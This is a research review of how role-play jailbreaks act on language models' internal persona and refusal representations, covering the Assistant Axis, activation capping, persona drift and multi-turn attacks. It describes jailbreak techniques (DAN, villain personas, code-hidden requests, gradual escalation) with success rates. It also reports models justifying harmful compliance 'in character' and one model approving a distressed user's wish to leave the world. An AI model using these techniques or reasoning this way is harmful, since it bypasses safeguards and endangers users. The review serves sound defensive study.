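Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to write prompts for 275 roles, from analysts and jesters to ghosts and a hive, with five prompts per role. Under each prompt, the model being studied answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.

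A judge model removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer over each role's remaining answers. If a model played a role fully in some answers but still identified as an AI in others, they kept two averages, one for each kind of answer. This gave 377 to 463 averages per model.

Next, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the averages differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Four directions captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. That is surprisingly few, given that each average contains thousands of numbers. One reason is that averaging over hundreds of answers removes whatever is specific to any one of them. In ordinary chat replies, the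 persona directions accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the replies' topics and wording.

The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction but closer to the middle of the other directions. So the biggest difference between roles is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant.

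The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers, and the Assistant's average is (6, 4). The pirate's average is (1, 2), the ghost's (0, 0) and the analyst's (5, 1), so the average role is (2, 1). The axis is (6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3), and dividing it by its length gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The projection on v is 7.2 for the Assistant, 4.6 for the analyst, 2.0 for the pirate and 0 for the ghost.

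### Was the axis there before post-training?

The base version of Gemma had almost the same persona directions as the finished model. The first three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts. However, the researchers had the base model read answers that the finished model had written. The result therefore shows that both versions represent these texts in much the same way, but not that the base model would play the roles the same way itself.

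Steering the base models is a better test. The researchers took the axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The steered base models described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious ones less often. They also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on the helpful people in the pre-training text and to gain associations such as being an AI later.

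The axis isn't equally clear in every model and language. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first principal component didn't separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, so the researchers recommend computing the axis by subtraction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted a separate axis for each of about 30 languages. The Chinese axis had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any language with plenty of training text. A monitor built from English conversations could therefore measure a model's persona incorrectly in Chinese.

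The axis may also partly measure the difference between a chat and a story. *"Many Are My Names"* (2026) found sparse-autoencoder features that move a model between Assistant and role-play when researchers strengthen or weaken them. The results suggest that the model separates the Assistant from a role-play persona partly with the same mechanisms that separate the Assistant from a story. A low score on the axis could then mean that the model is writing fiction, regardless of the character. That would fit the context account well, since a story is one of the textual cues that can make compliance more likely.

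### Steering during role-play jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with prompts from Shah and colleagues' collection, which cast the model as someone likely to go along with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5–4.5% when given the questions alone.

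This gap exaggerates how often the persona reversed a refusal, because many of the questions are harmless without the persona. In one, a business owner known for tax evasion explains how to reduce overhead costs, and in another, a student who cheats gives tips on difficult exams. A model that receives only the question has nothing to refuse, so its answer is harmless. The persona makes the model more willing to give a harmful answer, but it also turns a harmless question into a harmful one.

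When the researchers steered the models towards the Assistant, harmful answers became much less common, while refusals rose only slightly in some models. The models usually still answered but gave harmless advice. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism as a way to disrupt businesses before steering and a boycott afterwards. When Qwen, playing a hacker, was asked how to evade detection after steering, it recommended strong passwords and regular updates.

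Qwen's second answer reads as if the hacker had never been in the prompt. Steering may have worked by weakening the influence of the role-play text, so the model went back to the innocent reading of the question. This still supports the representation account, because it means the role-play text had much of its effect through this internal direction. But it is weaker evidence about prompts with plainly harmful requests, where ignoring the character wouldn't be enough and the model would have to refuse or redirect the request because of its content.

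Steering the models away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful. Without a jailbreak, it also made the models take on ordinary professional roles more completely. When playing an economist, Qwen normally described itself as a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose, which doesn't fit roles such as economist or engineer. At that strength, steering seems to add a style of its own as well as weaken the Assistant persona.

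### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that were fine already. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which only changes activations that have moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h does not change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

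In the two-number example, suppose τ is 7, close to the Assistant's average of 7.2. The pirate's activation, (1, 2), has a projection of 2, so the minimum is 2 − 7 = −5. Capping adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) and gives (5, 5), which has a projection of 7. An activation of (7, 4) has a projection of 8, which is above τ, so capping doesn't change it. The capped pirate activation still differs from the Assistant's because capping changes only the component along the axis.

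With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a cut of this size, a jailbreak that worked 65–89% of the time would still work about 26–35% of the time. The researchers chose the settings from many combinations using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the effect could be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

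This experiment comes close to a proper test of whether role-play jailbreaks depend on a persona state, because it used real jailbreaks, left the prompts unchanged, and prevented many of the harmful answers by blocking the internal movement. The researchers compared the axis with the first principal component, which worked less well. A random direction would be a more basic comparison, because a strong push in any direction could disrupt a jailbreak. The stable benchmark scores make general damage to the model less likely, but none of the four benchmarks measured harmless role-play or fiction, so a method that made the model worse at these could still score well.

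One conversation suggests that capping doesn't completely stop role-play. Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. So a model can play a criminal to some extent without helping with crimes. Something similar may happen in the two-number example, where the capped activation keeps the part of the pirate that doesn't lie along the axis.

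The Assistant Axis doesn't control compliance in general. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) studied models from five families that followed a source presented as reliable even when it was wrong. Removing the axis had little effect on this deference, while removing a separate direction for authority reduced it by 15–53 percentage points in four of the families. This makes the jailbreak results look more specific to personas. A prompt that relies on claimed authority, as many role-play scenarios do, could therefore work in a way that capping wouldn't prevent.

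### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

If leaving the Assistant persona caused harmful behaviour by itself, models should become more harmful the further they move from the Assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. They compared the model's position on the axis in the first turn with the share of harmful answers in the second.

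The correlation between distance from the Assistant and harmful answers was moderate (r = 0.39–0.52), so distance accounts for only about 15–27% of the variation. The models very rarely gave harmful answers when they started near the Assistant, but results varied widely when they started far away. For example, the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

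Distance from the Assistant persona isn't enough to distinguish a model playing an angel from one playing a demon. The researchers conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes it possible for the model to take on harmful traits, but doesn't determine which traits it takes on. On the representation account, another internal direction, such as the one for evil, would produce the difference between the two roles. On the context account, the word "demon" is enough, because a reader would expect a demon to give a harmful answer. Measuring the Assistant and evil directions in the same conversations would show whether they predict harm better together than separately. Steering a model towards evil while it plays an angel would test whether the evil direction affects its answers.

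### Drift without a jailbreak

Models also leave the Assistant persona when nobody is trying to jailbreak them, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three commercial models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models mostly stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

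In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted steadily away from the Assistant persona as a distressed user became attached to it, and it eventually responded with approval to the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama responded to the signs of serious distress by suggesting contact with other people. Cases like this are only illustrations, but these users never asked the model to play a character, so the drift can't have come from such an instruction.

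The Assistant persona may be less stable in coding sessions than these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with thousands of steps, and asked the model brief unrelated questions at different points. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model would typically say in a new chat that it has none, but after part of a coding session it might just answer "Python". On a scale from 0 to 3 of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after part of a session than after meaningless filler text of the same length. Among newer models, Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly drifted and Fable 5.1 was in between.

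Naming a favourite language is very different from helping with a crime, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which model judges the responses. Ding and colleagues compared five judge models, and the average score rose with some and fell with others. The study also measured only behaviour. Steering along the one internal axis they tested didn't recover the behavioural score, so this kind of drift may be largely unrelated to the movement that Lu and colleagues measured.

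### Does each message set the position afresh?

Lu and colleagues studied what moves a model along the Assistant Axis by turning 15,000 user messages into vectors that summarise their meaning. They used the vector for the latest message alone to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis. The predictions of position were good, with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect) of 0.53–0.77. Predictions of the change in position from the previous reply were poor, with an R² of 0.10.

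The second result is consistent with messages moving the model a lot. Suppose a how-to question always puts the model at 7 and an emotional message always puts it at 2. A how-to question then raises the position by 5 if it follows an emotional message and by 0 if it follows another how-to question. The latest message therefore predicts the position perfectly but predicts the change much less well. If each message instead moved the model a fixed distance from its previous position, the latest message would predict the change well. The actual results look more like the first case, in which the model has little inertia.

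They don't rule out inertia, because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. Someone who is describing a painful experience in the eighth turn was probably doing so in the seventh, so much about the earlier messages can be inferred from the latest one. Sending identical messages after different conversations would show how much of the position carries over from earlier turns.

Qwen's conversation as an information broker is a small version of this test. Requests for explanations moved it back towards the Assistant, while questions about the broker's background moved it further away. Qwen then refused half the time when asked for help getting a fake passport. But this request was different from the harmful ones it had answered earlier, and Qwen may be more likely to refuse it anyway. Asking about the passport immediately after the role prompt would show whether it is.

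A model isn't held very firmly in either the Assistant persona or a role-played one. A role-play prompt moves it away from the Assistant, and ordinary work can move it back. Lu and colleagues describe post-training as only loosely tethering the model to the Assistant. The model seems to have been tethered even more loosely to the information broker persona, since post-training favors a return to the Assistant but not to a broker.

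### Multi-turn role-play

Multi-turn jailbreaks suggest that earlier text can matter a great deal. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a professional role and approached a harmful request over at most seven turns. With Llama-3-8B, they eventually got a fully harmful answer for 94% of the requests in a public test set. The rate fell by 17.8 points without the role, to about three-quarters of the requests, and by 25.5 points without the conversation history.

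The researchers also kept the final request the same and changed only the history. The model complied less often when they reordered the earlier exchanges or removed some of them. Adding a refusal also reduced compliance, especially late in the conversation. These results show that the history helps cause the harmful answer. The effect of adding a refusal also fits Bayes' rule, because a refusal is strong evidence that the Assistant is speaking.

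Keeping only the last two exchanges led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the effect of role-play text simply grows with the amount of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes noise once its beginning is missing. This is plausible, since part of a story can be more confusing than none, but they don't test it separately.

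In Llama, the projection on the refusal direction was 2.35 for the original request. It fell to 0.13 after the first turn of role-play, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the fall happened in the first turn, although the researchers describe it as a steady drift away from refusal. The first turn introduced both the role and a milder version of the request, so the role may not be responsible for the whole drop. The later turns seem to have mostly kept the projection low.

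Li and colleagues interpret their results by saying that the conversation changes a hidden state, but they intervened only on the text. Their experiments show that accumulated text has an effect and that its order matters, but not that a persona persists in some way the text doesn't explain.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests that the model's own replies are an important part of the conversational context. As a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh turn. The user's messages later became milder, but the model's replies didn't become correspondingly safer, as would be expected if only the latest message mattered. The model may have continued in the direction of its own earlier answers, though the study doesn't show that the accumulated conversation was the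 only cause.

This seems to conflict with the broker conversation, in which Qwen returned to being the Assistant after a few ordinary questions. Both results may occur because the model tends to stay consistent with its most recent replies. By the end of the broker conversation, Qwen had given several helpful explanations in its normal voice, which would make the Assistant a more likely speaker. In the adversarial conversations, the model's latest replies were often harmful, and even a mild message could still be part of the same harmful project.

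In the coding sessions, by contrast, Ding and colleagues report that the tone had already changed at the first point they measured, a tenth of the way through, and that the change didn't grow after that. Parts of unrelated sessions changed the tone about as much, so the effect didn't depend on the history of a particular session. A single reminder of about 78 tokens restored the Assistant's usual tone in nearly all the models. However, the reminder told the model outright that it has no preferences, so the models may only have been following an instruction.

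### Conversation histories that change a model's personality

In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation can change a personality set by a system prompt. They gave eight models a personality, such as an agreeable tutor's, and then added a user message containing personality questions with answers that suggested the opposite personality. The models then answered a different questionnaire about the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). On the researchers' scale, 100% means that every targeted trait moved from one extreme to the other.

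On one of the questionnaires, GPT-4o shifted by 90% and DeepSeek-V3 by 96%, while filling the context with unrelated text had almost no effect. In GPT-4o, the shift grew with more turns. It also depended on the content of the answers, falling to between 10% and 40% in the four models tested with random answers.

DAN-style instructions to take on the opposite personality moved DeepSeek-V3 by 92% but GPT-4o by 0%, perhaps because GPT-4o had learned to resist such instructions. Example answers still moved GPT-4o, as we would expect if a model infers its character from the text without needing to be told.

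But the prompt consisted of questionnaire answers, so the model could have copied that pattern when it answered the test questionnaire, without changing in any other way. In realistic tutoring, mental health and customer support scenarios, the shift was at most about 30%, even in the more vulnerable models. So some of the change carried over to other behaviour, but the scores of 90% or more probably include a lot of copying.

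Changing one trait also changed the others, much more than the links between traits in people would suggest. For example, openness and neuroticism have a correlation of about −0.17 in people but had a correlation of −0.96 in the models. The answers may have moved the model along one broad direction from a pleasant character to an unpleasant one, or the model may simply have learned to give unflattering answers. Sandhan and colleagues argue that a persona emerges from the context rather than being fixed in the weights, but they couldn't tell these explanations apart because they had no access to the models' activations.

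### Is the persona stored or rebuilt?

A model keeps some internal information from one turn to the next. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, a model's attention heads store two vectors for each token they process, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier positions and then reads the values stored there. These vectors can therefore carry information about a character into a later reply.

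Any persona held in these stored vectors still depends on the text. When a conversation moves to another server, the provider usually discards the vectors and has the same model process the transcript again, which produces almost exactly the same vectors. In ordinary use, the model should therefore behave the same way whether a persona persists inside it or only the text persists. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the stored vectors without changing the text, or change the text without changing the vectors.

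*As X, Do Y* (2026) tried the second approach. The researchers removed a long persona description, leaving only a bland phrase about a thoughtful person, and inserted the internal vector that the full description had produced at the end of the prompt. They then measured how much the predictions for the next ten tokens differed from those made with the full description, on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was 3.05 without the inserted vector and 2.64 with it, so the vector closed only about 13% of the gap. Inserting vectors at several layers didn't help.

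A single vector was enough to shape the first one or two tokens, but after that the model needed to attend to the persona description. This is evidence against the idea that a prompt switches on a persona that then runs by itself. It is consistent with the steering results, because Lu and colleagues added their direction at every token, which continually renewed the state. A role-play prompt may also renew the state as long as the model keeps attending to it.

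Swapping the stored vectors without changing anything but the persona is difficult. When *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) replaced the whole store for one persona with the store for another, the swap also brought in traces of everything the second persona had written. The researchers added a control in which both stores came from exactly the same tokens, apart from the persona in the system prompt. Any test of whether a jailbreak persona persists internally would need a control like this.

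If the persona depends on text, repeating that text should help maintain it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that reinserting the full persona description during a simulated conversation reduced drift. More complicated rules for choosing when to reinsert it didn't improve overall stability.

Where the persona text appears also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) began with an accident in which an AI agent lost the system-level instructions that supported its persona. Although the conversation still contained the persona, the agent reverted towards the default assistant and denied that it could talk to the user through Discord, the chat service. Similarly, a villain who appears in the conversation may have little effect on refusal unless the model treats the villain as the one replying.

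## Why does a model in character comply when it recognises the harm?

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, because recognising harm and refusing are partly separate processes. Recognition here means only that the model's activations or written reasoning distinguish the request from a harmless one. Some role-play jailbreaks, including DAN, seem to weaken refusal while leaving recognition mostly intact. The contribution of a persona state is less clear, since jailbreaks without any character also weaken refusal.

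### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed it by subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, as in the pirate example. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

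Later work found more than one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that infinitely many directions can control refusal. These directions form cones, so mixing a few basic directions in any positive amounts gives another that works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them has much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A single direction is therefore still a good way to control refusal, although it isn't the whole mechanism.

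A bigger problem for explaining jailbreaks is that the direction's meaning is ambiguous. The models refused the harmful instructions in the comparison and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could represent harm, refusal or both.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the instruction, the accepted harmful instructions had activations like those of other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat-template markers that close the user's turn, their activations were more like those of other accepted instructions. So the model seems to represent harm at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, whether it will refuse.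 Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

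In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly produce the words that models use to refuse, which vary with context. This makes the refusal half of the test less informative, because if the refusal direction pushes the model towards the word "No", the answer would stay the same whether or not the model's assessment of the harm had changed. The harmfulness half is more convincing, because the harmfulness direction made the model give an answer that it doesn't use to refuse.

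A jailbreak can weaken refusal without affecting the recognition of harm only if the harmfulness and refusal directions are far enough apart. Suppose the harmfulness direction is (1, 0), the refusal direction is (0, 1) and a harmful request has the activation (5, 5). A role-play prompt that pushes the activation back by 6 along the refusal direction leaves (5, −1), so the refusal score falls from 5 to −1 while the harmfulness score stays at 5. If the refusal direction were (0.8, 0.6), which is much closer to the harmfulness direction, the same push would leave (0.2, 1.4) and the harmfulness score would fall to 0.2.

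In Llama-3.1-8B, they are close together in the middle layers and far apart in the late ones, as Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found. They then measured both scores for three kinds of successful jailbreak, just before the model began its reply:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low |
| Repeated rewriting of the request by another model | Low | High |
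| Hiding the request in computer code | Low | Low |

DAN, the only role-play jailbreak of the three, fits the idea that a model can recognise harm but not refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers had a similar effect, weakening the harmful–benign contrast mainly where the answer began. But the rewritten requests scored high on refusal and the model answered them anyway, so the refusal score before the reply doesn't fully determine what the model does.

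Chua and colleagues also report that the harmfulness signal is strong while the model writes its answer to a DAN prompt, and they conclude that the model knows what it is producing. This is weaker evidence, because they built the second harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful text should score high on it whether or not the model knows it is harmful. They also measured each jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, which raises the scores.

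Other researchers have concluded that jailbreaks do hide the harm from the model. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, studied seven jailbreaks in five models and found that they moved harmful requests towards the region of activation space for safe ones. But when the researchers translated their "safety" direction into words, it ran from refusal to agreement. Their probe may therefore have detected that the model was about to comply, rather than that it had misjudged the request.

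*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) has the same ambiguity. It found that most effective jailbreaks lowered a harmfulness score at the end of the request, but it measured that score at a token that also carries information about refusal. When the score was averaged over all the request's tokens instead, the reduction was smaller in three of the four models. In Qwen1.5-14B, a prompt that cast the model as an evil confidant lowered the score comparatively little but succeeded on 97% of requests.

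### Heroes, villains and written reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer offer a more direct way to look for recognition of harm. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, gave eight models 80 fictional characters to play, 20 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow and villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five harmful requests and rewrote each request as a scene that suited the character. These are the attack success rates for five of the models:

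| Model | Request alone | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 58% | 16% | 27% | 84% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% | 16% | 27% | 78% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 19% | 35% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 8% | 3% | 15% | 4% |
| CoSER-8B | 4% | 12% | 17% | 40% | 40% |

The requests succeeded fairly often even without a character, because they already contained persuasive arguments. Playing a paragon made most models safer than playing no character. Role-play itself therefore doesn't weaken refusal in most of these models, and the character's values matter a great deal. CoSER-8B, a model trained specifically for role-play, is an exception, since even good characters made it less safe. The largest change in compliance usually came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so a model doesn't need to play someone cruel to become compliant.

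Adding only a villain to the request, without rewriting it as a scene, raised the rate by 32 points in Qwen3-32B and 29 in DeepSeek. Writing the scene then changed it by −4 and +9 points, respectively. This suggests that a villain may have a larger effect than the professionals in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, where the persona alone had little effect. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, however, because the persuasive arguments in these requests may have had some of the effect that a scenario had in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment.

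Villains might also have complied more often because they were given requests that models refuse less often. To check this, Qin and colleagues swapped the requests between paragons and villains in Qwen3-32B. The paragons complied with 27% of their own requests and 18% of the villains', while the villains complied with 59% of both sets. In the main experiment, what appear to be the same characters and requests gave rates of 40% for paragons and 90% for villains, so the exact rates are unreliable, but villains complied much more often in both experiments.

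Qin and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of four models. They used the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people justify conduct they would normally consider wrong. They report that in 92% of successful jailbreaks with villains, the reasoning identified the harm and then justified complying, typically on the grounds that the character would comply. They call this pattern "knowing-but-doing".

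The 92% seems too high. It matches the share of Qwen3-32B's villain cases that contained such a justification, and the average across the four models was 73%. Qwen3-32B's reasoning noted the risk in only 66% of its villain cases, so at most 66% contained both the justification and a recognition of the risk. Even if all of those were successful jailbreaks, they would make up only 77% of the successes. The two shares, 92% and 66%, add up to 158%, so at least 58% of cases must have contained both. The same calculation gives 54–64% for DeepSeek and 48–54% for Qwen3-8B. Knowing-but-doing therefore occurs in roughly half to two-thirds of villain cases in these three models.

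The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, noted the risk in its reasoning in 93% of villain cases but gave a justification in only 17%, and it complied in 4%. We would expect this pattern if the justification mattered. However, the model also rarely stayed in character, so it may have refused simply because it rejected the role.

### Does the written reasoning show the cause?

Qin and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was just an excuse for an answer the model would have given anyway. A judge shown only the reasoning correctly predicted 93.5% of the time whether the model would comply. But this doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer. If the role-play prompt had already made compliance nearly certain before the model wrote any reasoning, the reasoning would predict the answer just as well.

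Llama-3.1-70B's results are evidence against the justification being necessary. The model wrote no reasoning, but its attack success rate was still 41 points higher when it played egoists than when it played flawed but good characters, compared with a 57-point difference for Qwen3-32B. Llama could have justified complying in a similar way internally, but Qin and colleagues didn't examine its activations.

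The same justification would also be expected in the reasoning of any model that follows a role-play prompt. The judge counted a case as "moral justification" if the model's reasoning justified complying as necessary to stay true to the character's traits or goals. In Bandura's theory, moral justification means presenting harm as serving a higher purpose. Staying in character is closer to following an instruction, so the reasoning may only reflect that the role-play instruction overrode safety training, as in Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives explanation.

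Qin and colleagues' defence, MD-Shield, partly tests whether models comply because they justify it as serving the character. They trained Qwen3-8B on 180 examples in which the reasoning mentions the temptation to comply for the sake of the character, rejects it and leads to a refusal in character. The attack success rate on new cases fell from 25.8% to 8.6%. But the examples also trained the model to refuse, and RealSafe-R1, a model trained on general safety reasoning, had a lower rate, 5.0%. So the improvement may not have come from rejecting this particular justification.

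Editing the reasoning would be a better test. A researcher could delete the justification, keep the sentence that notes the risk and let the model continue from there. If deleting the justification led to more refusals than deleting an unrelated sentence, the justification would be part of the reason the model complies.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li changed the model's internal state directly, which avoids the problem of interpreting its reasoning. In the steering experiment described earlier, they pushed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona and removed that direction at different layers while the steering continued:

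| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Steering only | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Steering, with removal two layers earlier | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Steering, with removal at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Steering, with removal two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Steering, with removal four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Steering, with removal of a random direction two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

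Removing the direction at the layer where it was added mostly just cancels the steering. The 85.9% from removal two layers later is better evidence, because it shows that the effect on refusal still depended on this direction. The table doesn't really support Zhong and Li's further conclusion that the persona controls refusal within a narrow band of late layers. Removal two layers before the steering layer couldn't have worked, because the researchers hadn't yet added the direction. The decline at later layers could just mean that the effect gradually spreads into other directions. If they had steered at a different layer, the band might have moved with it.

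They also argue that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Adding the refusal direction early in the network left refusals at 2.6%, but adding it after the steering raised them to between 42.8% and 65.5%. The early result is hard to interpret because one classifier marked 98% of those replies as unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them. The late result fits their argument, but adding the direction that late could also produce a refusal the model hadn't computed.

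If the compliant persona were just refusal with its sign reversed, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of −1. Zhong and Li measured these values instead:

| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The compliant persona is clearly a different direction from both refusal and the Assistant Axis. But its similarity of −0.18 with refusal is more than ten times as large as we would expect by chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in size. Moving 10 units along the persona direction therefore lowers the refusal score by 1.8. Strong steering could suppress refusal partly by this direct subtraction, a possibility that Zhong and Li rule out too quickly.

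The similarities with the Assistant Axis suggest this persona isn't the state Lu and colleagues measured in role-play jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks moved models away from the Assistant, while the compliant persona points very slightly towards it. The refusal direction is also nearly at right angles to the axis, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that pushing a model back towards the Assistant mostly produced harmless answers instead of refusals. A model could therefore become compliant while still in the Assistant persona, and it could also leave that persona and still be able to refuse.

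Calling the direction a persona may be misleading. Zhong and Li found it by comparing instructions to answer every question fully with instructions to withhold information, deflect or refuse. None of these instructions described a character, such as a pirate or a villain. They also extracted directions for traits such as evil, hostility and arrogance, but used these only to study the tone of the replies, not refusal.

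The steered Llama also produced less harmful content than the drop in refusals suggests. Of its replies, 56% counted as degenerate and neither refused nor contained harmful content. Another 42% counted as compliance, but that figure may be too high. On a scale of harmful detail from 0 to 3, where 1 means only generic background, the steered replies averaged 0.61. The same steering left the answers to 50 harmless questions coherent, so it didn't damage the model in general. Some of the degenerate replies may have been coherent but evasive, like those that Zhang and colleagues got from their cheerful personas.

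And because Zhong and Li used no role-play prompt, it remains open whether role-play jailbreaks produce this state.

### The model's picture of the user

A role-play prompt also gives the model information about who is asking. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan et al., 2024) tested whether this affects refusal in Llama 2 13B, using 100 harmful requests that another model had rewritten to sound less suspicious. Llama answered 39% of them with nothing added, 46% with added statements that made the user sound curious, and 13% with statements that made the user sound like a lawbreaker. Claims that the user was altruistic made almost no difference, perhaps because Llama gave little weight to self-praise.

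Steering had a larger effect. Steering the model away from its representation of a selfish user led it to answer 53% of the requests, while steering it directly away from refusal raised the rate only to 42%.

To find out why, researchers inserted the steered activations into a separate prompt for the model to explain the user's motives. The explanations became more charitable. After a request for misinformation about a current event, for example, the model described a fictional study meant to make readers think critically. This suggests that the model complies because it interprets the request as less harmful, rather than in spite of recognising the harm.

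The requests probably made this easier, because rewriting had left them ambiguous and made about 10% of them inoffensive. The "selfish user" direction also had a similarity of 0.88 with the researchers' refusal direction, so steering away from it may have been mostly another way of weakening refusal. The 11-point advantage over direct steering is not very reliable with only 100 requests.

Still, something like this could happen in role-play. A request for a threat briefing in a military office suggests that the user is an officer with a legitimate purpose. This would help explain why Llama refused to help carry out an activity but often agreed to analyse it. It can't fully explain why Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts worked, because those left the recognition of harm mostly intact.

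### Does role-play have a mechanism of its own?

If role-play jailbreaks work because of a persona state, they should produce different activations in the model from jailbreaks without a character. Ball and colleagues tested four older models with many kinds of jailbreak, including villain characters, rules against refusing, poems and nonsense strings. For each kind, they averaged the activations for requests with the jailbreak and subtracted the average for the same requests without it. They call the difference a jailbreak vector.

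The vectors were fairly similar, with most cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and one could be used in place of another. Subtracting the evil confidant's vector from successful jailbreaks of all kinds left only 0–11% working, depending on the model. Subtracting the vector from the nonsense strings stopped every jailbreak, including those with a villain, in the three models where the researchers tested it. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57–71% working. Adding the evil confidant's vector to plain harmful requests made 61–84% of them succeed, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

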